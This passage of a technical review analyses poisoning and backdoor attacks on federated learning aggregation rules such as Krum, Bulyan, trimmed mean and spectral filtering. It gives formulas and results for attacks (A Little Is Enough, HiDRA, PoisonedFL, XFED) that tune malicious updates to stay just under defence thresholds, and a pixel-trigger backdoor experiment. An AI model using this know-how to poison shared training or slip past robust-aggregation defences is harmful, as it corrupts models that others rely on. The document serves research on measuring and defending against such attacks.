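| Fang and colleagues, against Krum | Against the sign of each honest change | Whether Krum still selects the update | The rule, and honest updates or an estimate |
| *A Little Is Enough* | Along the standard deviations | The numbers of honest and malicious clients | An estimate of the average and spread |
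| Inner-product manipulation | Against the honest average | The attacker's choice of $\varepsilon$ | An estimate of the average |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | Any of three fixed directions | Distances between honest updates | Honest updates or an estimate |
| PoisonedFL | Random signs, fixed for all rounds | Past movement of the shared model | Past shared models |
| XFED | Against the device's own honest update | Past movement of the shared model | Own data and past shared models |

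The attacker needs a continuous, or at least finely graded, step size to stop just short of the point at which the server would discard or weaken its update. The attack on trimmed mean and the median is an exception, because any value outside the range of the honest clients' values has the same effect.

In most of these attacks, a simple rule fixes the direction of the update, and the attacker then searches for one number, however many parameters the model has. That search is much narrower than Mozaffari and colleagues suggest when they say that a large update space lets malicious clients search for the most poisonous update. The large search space was an obstacle for Fang and colleagues, who had to settle for an approximation. PoisonedFL does not search for a good direction at all.

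A wider search might find stronger attacks. The effect of an attack depends on which of the three fixed directions the attacker picks, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left finding the best direction to future work. The attack in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) predicts an honest model from the history of shared models, then fine-tunes that model until its accuracy is low, while keeping the changes small. Like the backdoor attacks, it can adjust each parameter separately, so a high-dimensional space offers it options that tuning a magnitude along one prescribed direction would miss.

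## What the mathematics says about the number of parameters

Min-Max and similar attacks have more leeway when honest updates lie further apart, as they usually do in models with more parameters. This argument that high dimension helps attackers holds for only some aggregation rules. In several of the proofs, the number of parameters is also a proxy for how much honest clients' updates differ.

### A distance test adds up small differences

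Suppose a model has $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters, and honest clients' values for each parameter vary independently around their average with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.001$. The server evaluates updates by their distances from one another.

1. An honest update differs from the honest average $\mu$ by about 0.001 in each parameter. The squares add up to $d\sigma^2 = 1$, so the update lies at a distance of about 1 from $\mu$.
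2. Two honest updates deviate from $\mu$ independently, so the squared distance between them is about $2d\sigma^2 = 2$.
3. The attacker sends $\mu$ with a single parameter raised by $\gamma$. Its squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2 = 1 + \gamma^2$.
4. This is no more than the squared distance between two honest updates as long as $\gamma \le \sigma\sqrt{d} = 1$.

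Distance alone doesn't distinguish two updates that differ slightly in every parameter from two that differ enormously in one. An attacker can therefore shift one parameter by a thousand times its normal variation.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, derived this leeway for several rules. For Brute, which averages the $n - f$ updates that lie closest together, the permitted shift grows as $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Krum permits more, again because the malicious updates are identical. With the smallest number of clients Krum allows, $n = 2f + 3$, each update is scored on its $f + 1$ nearest neighbours. A malicious update has $f - 1$ copies of itself at zero distance and needs only two honest neighbours, so its score is about $2(d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2)$. An honest update scores about $2(f+1)d\sigma^2$. Krum therefore selects a malicious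 update as long as the shift $\gamma$ is below about $\sigma\sqrt{fd}$, which is 5.2 in the example if 27 clients are malicious.

Measuring distance differently does not solve the problem. If the server compares only the largest difference in any single parameter, the attacker can no longer hide one extreme value, but it can still shift every parameter by nearly the permitted maximum. The combined size of those shifts again grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

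El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a digit classifier with about 80,000 parameters and 57 clients, 27 of them malicious. The attackers stopped after 50 rounds, but under Krum the model was still useless 950 rounds later. On CIFAR10, with 18 of 39 clients malicious, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. Brute withstood the attack with five attackers among eleven clients, but failed when the server took larger steps. It is also impractical because it compares all possible subsets, about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ for 57 clients. These shares of malicious clients are extreme, and the results depended on the server's step size. With a quarter of the clients malicious and a smaller step, Krum withstood the attack on the digits, but the model learned slowly. The $\sqrt{d}$ argument gives the size of the permitted shift but not how much harm it does.

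The Min-Max constraint leads to the same growth. In high dimension, nearly all pairs of honest updates are about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the constraint becomes $d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2 \le 2d\sigma^2$ whatever direction the attacker picks. The attacker can put the whole allowance on one parameter or spread it over many. An allowance of 1 spread evenly over a million parameters shifts each by 0.001, or one standard deviation, which is the update from *A Little Is Enough* with $z = 1$.

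### Bulyan adds a test for each parameter

To stop the concentrated attack, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a rule called Bulyan, which works in two stages.

1. The server runs a rule such as Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has $n - 2f$ of them.
2. For each parameter, the server takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to it.

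Most of the selected updates come from honest clients, so an extreme value in one parameter is far from the median and the second stage removes it. The paper proves that, in each parameter, the aggregate differs from an honest client's value by $O(s/\sqrt{d})$ on average, where $s$ is the spread of the whole update. In the example, $s = \sigma\sqrt{d} = 1$, so the possible shift in one parameter falls from about 1 to the order of 0.001.

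The paper describes Bulyan as narrowing the attacker's leeway from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $1/\sqrt{d}$, but the two figures use different scales. The first holds the spread of each parameter fixed, and the second holds the spread of the whole update fixed. On a common scale, the improvement is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$, which for a million parameters is a thousand rather than a million. The proof also gets its per-parameter figure by dividing the total spread by $\sqrt{d}$, as if every parameter varied equally. And if the attacker shifts all million parameters by 0.001 each, every parameter stays within the bound while the aggregate moves by 1. Bulyan therefore limits how the attacker can distribute the shift across parameters, but limits its total length much less.

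Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f + 3$ clients, compared with $2f + 3$ for Krum. To tolerate nine attackers, it needs 39 clients instead of 21, and it then averages only three of the 39 values for each parameter. Discarding the rest slows learning when nobody attacks. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the slowdown was small when clients trained on batches of at least 24 digit images or 36 CIFAR10 images. With nine attackers among 39 clients, a model trained with Bulyan was as accurate as one trained on the average of the honest updates alone.

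### Error bounds for the median and the trimmed mean

Rules that treat each parameter separately rule out the concentrated attack from the start. Yin and colleagues proved how far from the best model training with such rules can end up. In their setting, each of $n$ clients holds $N$ data points from the same distribution, a share $\alpha = f/n$ of clients is malicious, and the error has a single, sharply defined minimum. Up to constants and logarithms, the distance from the best model is at most

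$$V\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nN}} + \frac{1}{N}\right) \quad \text{for the median,} \qquad v\,d\left(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}\right) \quad \text{for the trimmed mean.}$$

Here $V$ measures how much the whole gradient varies across data points, $v$ measures the same variation for a single parameter, and $\beta \ge \alpha$ is the share of values that the server trims from each end. In Yin and colleagues' linear regression example, $V$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$, and the term due to the attackers grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for the median and as $d$ for the trimmed mean.

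Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the trimmed mean is worse, or that either rule's error is this large. If every parameter is off by at most $e$, the whole model is off by at most $e\sqrt{d}$, so the second factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for the trimmed mean may come from the method of proof. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on $d$ may not be the best possible.

They also proved a lower bound. When the data follow a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

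$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nN}} .$$

The second term is the ordinary error of estimating $d$ numbers from $nN$ data points, and it is present even without attackers. The first term is the error that attackers add, and it does not contain $d$. So, at least for identically distributed data, this lower bound is compatible with a rule under which extra parameters give attackers no extra influence.

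The guarantee for the median also requires $\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, to be less than one half, which is rarely true in federated learning. Even without the logarithmic factor, a model with a million parameters would need more than four million clients in every round, whereas typical cross-device systems select at most a few thousand.

### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

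Researchers in robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand corrupted data, have found rules whose error bounds do not contain $d$. These rules rely on the fact that malicious updates can shift the average in a direction only by increasing the spread of updates in that direction.

If a share $\alpha$ of the updates moves the average by $\delta$, those updates must lie about $\delta/\alpha$ from the honest average, which adds roughly $\alpha(\delta/\alpha)^2 = \delta^2/\alpha$ to the variance in that direction. In spectral filtering, the server repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes or down-weights the outliers along it, until the greatest variance is below a threshold $T$. This limits the attackers to a shift of about $\sqrt{\alpha T}$.

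The threshold has to allow for variation among honest updates. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, report that implementations and proofs use thresholds between $\sqrt{20}\,\|\Sigma\|_2$ and $9\|\Sigma\|_2$, where $\|\Sigma\|_2$ is the greatest variance of honest updates in any direction. The permitted shift is then of order $\sqrt{\alpha \|\Sigma\|_2}$.

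In the running example, 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and honest updates have a variance of $10^{-6}$ in every direction. A threshold of $9 \times 10^{-6}$ limits the shift to about 0.0013. Under the distance test, 20 updates each displaced by 1 would move a plain average of the accepted updates by 0.2, or about 150 times as far.

Most of this advantage disappears when clients are few. The variance of $10^{-6}$ describes an unlimited supply of honest updates, but the server sees only 80. These 80 can vary in at most 79 directions, and their total variance is still about 1, so at least one direction must have a variance of 1/79 or more. That is about 0.013, some ten thousand times $10^{-6}$. With a threshold of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, the server would keep removing honest clients. If it uses nine times the actual variance instead, the permitted shift rises to about 0.15, which is little better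 than 0.2.

Choudhary and colleagues mention that $\|\Sigma\|_2$ may itself depend on $d$, and here it does because there are far more parameters than clients. The published guarantees require enough honest updates for their average to stay stable when a few are removed. Filtering can be fully effective only if the number of clients is comparable to the number of directions in which their updates differ.

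### An attack on filtering, and an answer to it

Choudhary and colleagues found a more practical weakness, which is that computing the direction of greatest variance exactly by the standard method takes time proportional to $d^3$. They estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, which scales to more than 20 years for the 1.7 million parameters of their largest network. Implementations therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

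Their attack, HiDRA, uses up the allowance in each chunk. All malicious clients send the honest average shifted by a distance $z$ towards zero and beyond, where

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{T - \sigma_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2}}$$

and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the server's estimate of the greatest honest variance. This brings the variance up to the threshold without crossing it, so the filter removes none of the malicious updates. With the paper's settings ($T = \sqrt{20} \times 10^{-5}$, $\sigma_{\max}^2 = 10^{-5}$ and $\alpha = 0.2$), $z$ is 0.014 and the average of one chunk moves by about 0.003. Shifts in different chunks are at right angles to one another, so $c$ chunks give a total that is $\sqrt{c}$ times as large. For 1,700 chunks, the total is about 0.12. Since the number of chunks is proportional to $d$, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ has returned.

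With 20 of 100 clients malicious, HiDRA reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 94% to 7%. It lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 62 on CIFAR10. Earlier attacks had little effect against the same defence. When the attackers knew only their own clients' data, accuracy on the three datasets fell by 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. The measured shift also grew with $\sqrt{d}$ almost exactly as predicted. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, so differences between clients' datasets cannot explain these results.

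The paper then argues that the computational bottleneck is fundamental, because any rule with a dimension-free guarantee could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance, at least for certain sets of updates. That argument doesn't establish the cubic running time, however, and the paper notes that approximate methods take time proportional to $n^2 d$. With 100 clients, the server can find the direction exactly from the 100 × 100 inner products between updates. This takes seconds for 1.7 million parameters, so cutting updates into chunks was the implementers' choice.

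With so few clients, filtering whole updates might not have helped much either. If honest values vary independently, as in the running example, repeating the calculation with 80 honest clients for a thousand separate chunks gives a combined shift of about 0.15, the same as for the whole update.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a filter that does not need chunks. Two of the researchers who helped to design it had earlier co-written the HiDRA paper.

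1. The server multiplies all updates by a random matrix, which shrinks them to a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$ and approximately preserves the distances between them.
2. It estimates the direction of greatest variance among the short vectors.
3. It removes each client with a probability proportional to how far the client's vector lies from the average along that direction, so the furthest one always goes.
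4. It repeats the last two steps until the greatest variance stops changing, a fixed number of rounds has passed, or too few clients remain. It then averages the remaining updates at full length.

RandEigen's running time is nearly proportional to $nd$, and it has no fixed threshold that an attacker could stay just below. Lee and colleagues report that it counters ten attacks, including HiDRA, and lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points when there is no attack.

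The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It applies when at most one client in twelve is malicious, and only to the expected result over the server's random choices. It limits the shift to $\sqrt{20}\,(2/\alpha + 2)$ times the greatest honest spread in any direction. This factor does not depend on $d$. However, it rises from about 121 when 8% of clients are malicious to about 900 when only 1% are, although fewer attackers should do less damage. For 100 clients in the running example, the guarantee permits a shift of more than 12, whereas eight attackers who merely passed the distance test could move the average by 0.08. Lee and colleagues also warn that limiting the shift in each round may not stop an attack that reaches its goal through many small shifts.

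In RandEigen's first step, the server compares the updates in a handful of dimensions and loses almost nothing, because the distances between them barely change. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) similarly reports that projecting updates into fewer dimensions speeds up aggregation, while accuracy follows the same trends as without projection. If the distances stay the same, so does the attacker's leeway, so comparing updates in fewer dimensions does not by itself reduce that leeway.

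### Poisoned data points in large linear models

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) addresses the question for data poisoning. A model with $D$ parameters trains on $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned data points. Each point contributes one gradient, as if it were a client with a single example, and the server combines the gradients with a robust rule.

He starts from the idea that an attacker who controls a data point may be able to produce any gradient, which he calls gradient inversion. In linear regression, a model $w$ predicts $w^T x$ for a point with features $x$ and label $y$, and the gradient of the squared error is $(w^T x - y)\,x$. To produce a gradient $g$, the attacker sets $x = g$ and $y = w^T g - 1$. This makes the term in brackets 1, so the gradient is $g$.

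Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two labels, but it does not hold in general for that model. For example, if the model has one parameter, equal to 1, no point labelled 0 or 1 produces a gradient below about −0.28.

The main theorem covers norm clipping and the geometric median, which is the vector with the smallest sum of distances to all the gradients. It requires $D \ge 1024$, feature vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction (isotropic), and

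$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}, \qquad H \ge 6272\, D \ln D .$$

Then, for any model $w$ the attacker wants, with probability at least $1 - 2/D$ there are $P$ poisoned points that make $w$ a stationary point, so training stops if it reaches $w$. The proof for the geometric median has a simple structure.

1. The attacker chooses poisoned points whose gradient at $w$ is zero. In linear regression, it can draw ordinary-looking features and label them $w^T x$.
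2. The geometric median of all the gradients is then zero if the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, add up to a vector no longer than $P$.
3. In high dimension, honest gradients point in nearly random directions and mostly cancel. The expected value of a rescaled gradient has length at most $12/\sqrt{D}$.
4. The sum over $H$ honest points therefore has a length of at most about $12H/\sqrt{D}$, plus some random variation. The condition on $D$ is equivalent to $13H/\sqrt{D} \le P$, which leaves room for that variation.

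An honest point contributes only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of its gradient's length in the right direction, whereas the attacker can align its gradients completely. With 10,000 parameters, one poisoned point can therefore offset roughly a hundred honest ones. Gradient inversion fails in logistic regression, but the proof for the geometric median still holds because it needs only points with zero gradient, such as $x = 0$. The proof for norm clipping requires poisoned gradients that cancel the honest sum, so it needs a further argument for logistic regression.

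Hoang concludes that if one point in a hundred is poisoned, a model can be trained securely only if it has at most 1.7 million parameters. The theorem supports this only for enormous datasets. With $H/P = 100$ and $D = 1.69$ million, the second condition requires about 150 billion honest points. Hoang remarks that the proof also works with fewer honest points if $P \ge 728\sqrt{H \ln D}$. For a model of this size, though, poisoned points could then be a minority only if there were more than about 7.6 million honest points, and as few as 1% only if there were about 76 billion. The theorem also does not show that training reaches the attacker's model from its usual starting point.

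His simulations use much smaller datasets and different rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. He generated 5,000 honest points from a linear model with 5,000 parameters, whose $k$-th coefficient was $1/\sqrt{k}$, and from a logistic model with 1,000 parameters. He then trained on only the first $d$ features. The attacker sent gradients, multiplied by 1,000, that pushed the model directly away from the true coefficients.

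As $d$ increased, the error first fell, because the model could use more of the signal, then rose until it exceeded the error of an untrained model. Two poisoned gradients among 5,002 were enough to seriously harm linear regression with the trimmed mean. The best value of $d$ became smaller as the number of poisoned points increased.

Hoang found the same U-shaped curves for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST when he trained linear classifiers on random features of the images, with as little as one poisoned gradient in a batch of 1,000. However, part of the rise in the synthetic experiments came from ordinary overfitting, since the logistic model also overfitted without poisoning.

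For federated learning, the most important limit is that an honest client normally averages over many data points, which makes its update less random. Hoang conjectures, but could not prove, that if each honest client holds $N$ points, the threshold rises to about $D \ge N H^2/P^2$, where $H$ and $P$ now count clients. He also expects the vulnerable range to start at larger values of $D$ for neural networks, because an attacker may not be able to produce every gradient and honest gradients do not point equally in all directions.

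### Number of parameters or amount of disagreement

All these arguments use the number of parameters, but the length of the shift that a distance test permits depends only on the total spread of honest updates, $s$, which is their typical distance from the honest average. If we add a million parameters that honest clients never change, the distances between honest updates stay the same, and so does the permitted shift. The test also permits the same total shift for a model with one parameter and a spread of 1 as for the model with a million parameters and a spread of 0.001 in each, because $s$ is 1 in both.

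Dimension does matter for how unusual that shift is. In the model with one parameter, a shift of 1 is ordinary variation. In the larger model, it is a thousand standard deviations in whatever direction the attacker chooses. The quantity that captures this is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{\|\Sigma\|_2},$$

which is roughly the number of directions in which honest clients disagree. A distance test permits a shift of $\sqrt{r}$ times the greatest honest spread in any direction. If all parameters vary equally and independently, $r = d$, and we get the argument of El Mhamdi and colleagues. If honest clients disagree along a single line, $r = 1$ however large the model is. A sample of $h$ honest updates can never have an $r$ above $h - 1$, which is why spectral filtering gained so little with 80 honest clients.

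The unused parameters can still help an attacker. Under a distance test, the attacker can put all the deviation the test allows into these parameters, much as Neurotoxin puts a backdoor in parameters that honest clients barely update. The median would prevent this, because every honest client sends zero for the unused parameters.

Whether an untargeted attack can reverse training depends on how $s$ compares with the length of the honest average. If the malicious updates lie at the permitted distance $s = (1 + \varepsilon)\|\mu\|_2$ from $\mu$, the condition for inner-product manipulation to reverse a plain average, $\varepsilon > (n - f)/f$, becomes

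$$\frac{s}{\|\mu\|_2} > \frac{n}{f} .$$

With 20% malicious clients, the condition requires the spread of honest updates to be more than five times the length of their average. In Hoang's setting, rescaled honest gradients have a spread of about 1 and an average of length about $1/\sqrt{D}$, so the ratio on the left is $\sqrt{D}$. The condition becomes $D > (n/f)^2$, which for a small share of attackers is his theorem without the constant 169. If each client averages over $N$ independent points, the spread $s$ falls to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the condition becomes his conjecture for clients. Dimension appears in both the theorem and the conjecture because it raises the ratio of the spread to the length of the average. Small batches also raise this ratio, and El Mhamdi and colleagues found that smaller batches made their attack more effective.

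### A limit that holds with a single parameter

Collecting more data per client reduces only the differences between client updates that are due to chance. Clients whose data follow different distributions would send different updates even with unlimited data, and this sets a limit that no aggregation rule can overcome.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, and the server knows that two of them may be malicious. Eight clients send updates that move the parameter toward 0, and two send updates that move it toward 1. These updates have at least two possible explanations.

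- The two clients at 1 are malicious. All honest clients want 0, so the correct value is 0.
- Two of the clients at 0 are malicious. The honest clients are the other six at 0 and the two at 1, so the correct value is 0.25.

The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Any answer is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. Further rounds don't help, because each client can keep behaving the same way in both cases.

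For $n$ clients of which $f$ may be malicious, with the $f$ dissenting clients at a distance $G$ from the rest, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{f}{2(n-f)}\,G \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\;s ,$$

where $s$ is the spread of the honest clients in the second case. The formula does not contain the number of parameters. In a larger model, $G$ is the distance between the two groups' preferred models, and the argument is the same whether they differ in one parameter or in a million.

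For a small share of attackers $\alpha$, this lower limit is close to $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\alpha}\,s$. All the disagreement here lies along one line, so $s$ is also the greatest spread in any direction. Spectral filtering achieves the same dependence on $\alpha$ and $s$, up to a constant factor. In Yin and colleagues' setting, where all clients draw from the same distribution, the attackers' contribution of $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ shrinks to zero as clients collect more data, but here it stays at 0.125 however much data the ten clients have.

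## Experiments against servers that accept numerical updates

Theoretical results relate an attacker's leeway to how much honest clients' updates differ, but they give little indication of how much a given shift lowers accuracy. Researchers measure this loss in simulations by training a model with some malicious clients, training it again without them, and comparing the two accuracies.

### Small shifts among 51 clients

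Baruch and colleagues tested the *A Little Is Enough* attack with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. All clients drew their data from the same distribution, and the attackers saw only their own data. Without an attack, the digit classifier, with about 80,000 parameters, reached 96.1% accuracy, and the CIFAR10 model, with about a million parameters, reached 59.6%.

In the first experiment, which tested how large a shift has to be, all 51 clients moved every parameter by $z$ standard deviations and the server took a plain average.

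| Shift $z$ | Digits, 80,000 parameters | CIFAR10, 1 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attack harmed the larger model far more, but that model also had the harder task. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Clients training a digit classifier soon send similar updates, while on CIFAR10 their updates differ more, which lets an attacker's updates deviate further without standing out.

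In the attack, 20% of clients sent updates shifted by one standard deviation on CIFAR10. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under a plain average. These drops must be relative to the original accuracy of 59.6%, so the models ended at roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. The plain average, which has no defense, did best because averaging dilutes a small shift, whereas Krum uses a single client's update unchanged. Even with 5% of clients malicious, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. Bulyan's first stage can raise the attackers' share of the updates. In the digit test, it kept 27 of the 51 updates, and up to 12 of those could be malicious, which raised the attackers' share from 24% to as much as 44%.

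The same paper also reports a backdoor test. The 12 attackers trained on images with a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in one corner, labelled as class 0, and kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. When the server used trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan on the digits, the model put at least 99.9% of images with the square in class 0, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR10 the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of images, but ordinary accuracy dropped from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, which a server might notice if it knew what accuracy to expect. Under a plain average, the backdoor worked on 37% of digits and 7% of CIFAR10 images. When the attackers used a larger shift on the digits, the backdoor worked on every image under the plain average too.

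A backdoor therefore requires only very small changes to each parameter if training can adjust all the parameters together. However, the attackers took part in every round, so the test does not measure how long a backdoor lasts after they leave, which is the problem Neurotoxin addresses.

### Pushing one way for thousands of rounds

Xie and colleagues compared PoisonedFL with the older attacks in a larger simulation. It had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was malicious, and the server selected 10% of clients per round. The attacks by Fang and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and *A Little Is Enough*, had access to every honest update, and those tailored to an aggregation rule also used that rule. PoisonedFL used only the models that the server shared with clients.

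Besides the familiar rules, they tested two defences that use the direction of updates. FLTrust trains a reference update on a small clean dataset held by the server and weights each client by how similar its update is to the reference. FLAME, in their description, groups clients' models by the angles between them and discards suspicious groups. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10, where random guessing scores 10%, after 10,000 rounds of training a convolutional network. The network's published layers amount to between 1.2 and 2.1 million parameters, depending on how it handles image borders.

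| Server's rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, tailored | Min-Max | *A Little Is Enough* | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 65.1 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 65.4 | 10.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 64.8 | 10.0 |
| Norm clipping | 65.0 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 37.1 | 64.0 | 10.0 |
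| FLTrust | 65.2 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 11.2 |
| FLAME | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 19.9 |

Apart from *A Little Is Enough*, the older attacks lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points under the four robust rules in the middle rows. None of the older attacks had an effect under FLTrust or FLAME. PoisonedFL reduced most of the models to guessing. Across five datasets and nine servers, it lowered accuracy by at least 16 points in every case, and to near or below the level of guessing in 29 of 45.

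Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the older attacks changing direction between rounds. When they ran the attack of Fang and colleagues against trimmed mean on digits, the malicious updates reversed about 10% of their signs from one round to the next for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model performed badly. In about the last 1,500 rounds, the updates reversed more than 40% of their signs, and the model recovered.

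The choice of random signs made little difference to PoisonedFL. Xie and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 attack with six random sets of signs under norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME, and none of the 18 models scored above 19.4%. A scaling factor of 100,000 did about as much damage as the tuned one under the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping, but tuning mattered under Multi-Krum and other defences that reject whole updates. Xie and colleagues also tried giving every parameter the same magnitude, so that each one could take only two values in a round. This weakened the attack against some defences, including Multi-Krum and FLTrust, but made little difference against the rest, so the attacker gains little from a continuum of values against several rules.

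An attack can still do more harm with less movement if its direction is well chosen. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean, which computes a direction from the honest updates, moved the model a distance of about 61 from its starting point and cut accuracy from 91.7% to 30.0%. PoisonedFL moved the model about 657 and left accuracy at 46.1%. This is one of only two cases in which an older attack clearly outperformed PoisonedFL, but it supports Mozaffari and colleagues' view that the freedom to search is valuable.

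### Attackers that do not communicate

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED, in which each infected device computes its update alone, on six datasets against a plain average and nine defences. Several of these defences look for groups of suspicious clients:

- Clipped-Clustering shortens long updates, splits the updates into two groups and averages the larger group.
- SignGuard groups clients by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries.
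- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another.
- FreqFed looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates.

Two of their models differ in size by a factor of about 150. The digit network has about 532,000 parameters, and they trained it with 100 clients. The other model is a logistic regression with about 3,400 parameters that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. Each of its 30 clients holds the recordings of one real person. In both cases 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy before and after the stronger version of XFED, averaged over the last tenth of training.

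| Server's rule | Digits, 532,000 parameters | Activities, 3,400 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0 → 13.6 | 97.0 → 36.9 |
| Median | 94.6 → 82.4 | 94.3 → 82.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 → 79.5 | 96.8 → 81.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 → 82.1 | 96.5 → 86.0 |
| Clipped-Clustering | 94.1 → 14.0 | 97.1 → 52.8 |
| SignGuard | 95.3 → 14.1 | 97.2 → 52.7 |
| FreqFed | 94.3 → 13.5 | 94.8 → 43.5 |
| FoolsGold | 94.8 → 58.7 | 97.2 → 90.4 |
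| FLAME | 93.3 → 14.1 | 94.9 → 38.7 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 → 88.1 | 96.1 → 94.2 |

Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED breaks every defence except FLTrust, but the damage varied widely, and the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum kept both models at about 80% or better. These older, simpler rules did better here than most of the newer filters. Mouri and colleagues suggest that this is because a filter either removes an update or accepts all of it, and XFED is designed to stay just within the filter's limit, whereas rules that treat each parameter separately still cut off part of the attack. This explanation does not cover Multi-Krum, which also accepts or rejects whole updates.

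Surprisingly, the isolated attackers outperform the coordinated ones. Mouri and colleagues credit their estimate of the step size, but their notation suggests another possible reason. They usually call the vector that a client sends an update, but in the appendix they write it as the client's whole model, which is the shared model plus the client's change. If their code does the same, pushing against that vector shrinks all the parameters towards zero in every round. The direction of the attack would then hardly change over time, and XFED would have the same advantage as PoisonedFL without any communication between attackers.

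### Model size

An attack can succeed without a large number of parameters. The activity model is about 158 times smaller than the digit network, but XFED did nearly the same damage to both under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Under the other rules except FLTrust, the digit network lost 21 to 37 points more than the activity model.

Min-Max had the opposite result, doing 15 to 21 points more damage to the small model than to the large one under a plain average, Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME. This fits the argument that the attacker's leeway depends on how much honest updates differ. Each client in the activity data is a different person and trains on batches of 32 examples, while the digit clients hold random shares of one dataset and use batches of 256. Honest updates therefore probably differ more in the activity model, relative to their average, and Min-Max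 bases its step size on those differences. The tasks and client numbers also differ, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

Xie and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, with the same number of clients, number of rounds and heterogeneity setting. Under trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on the digits and 12.6 on the clothing images, while Min-Max lowered it by 3.5 and 8.3 points, respectively. Changing only the task can therefore more than triple the damage.

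The closest thing to the reverse experiment is a test in which Mouri and colleagues trained a three-layer network and the deeper AlexNet on Fashion-MNIST. XFED did more damage to AlexNet under four of the ten rules and less under six. Under FLAME, the loss was 44 points for the three-layer network and 68 for AlexNet, while under Clipped-Clustering it was 42 and 20. The two networks differ in depth and type as well as size. The figures for the older attacks are also suspect. Under the plain average, median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, the published losses from Min-Max, *A Little Is Enough* and Fang and colleagues' attack are the same for both networks, except for one that differs by 0.1, which is unlikely if the networks were trained separately.

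None of these experiments varies the number of parameters while holding everything else fixed. Choudhary and colleagues measured how far HiDRA moves the aggregate as dimension grows, and Hoang varied the number of features in linear models, but neither result shows how accuracy under these attacks depends on the size of a neural network. A clean test would be to train one type of network at several widths with the same clients and data, and record both the spread of honest updates and the accuracy.

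### Heterogeneous data, knowledge and numbers

Xie and colleagues varied heterogeneity on CIFAR10 by changing how strongly each class of image was concentrated in one group of clients, from an even spread to complete separation. The older attacks were less effective when the data were evenly spread, because honest updates then differ less. PoisonedFL, whose step size does not depend on those differences, was effective at every setting.

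Mouri and colleagues found no such increase for XFED. As heterogeneity rose, the attack's effect stayed about the same on the digits and shrank on Purchase. Accuracy without an attack also fell on Purchase, which left less accuracy for the attack to remove, so a loss measured in percentage points can hide an increase in the attacker's leeway.

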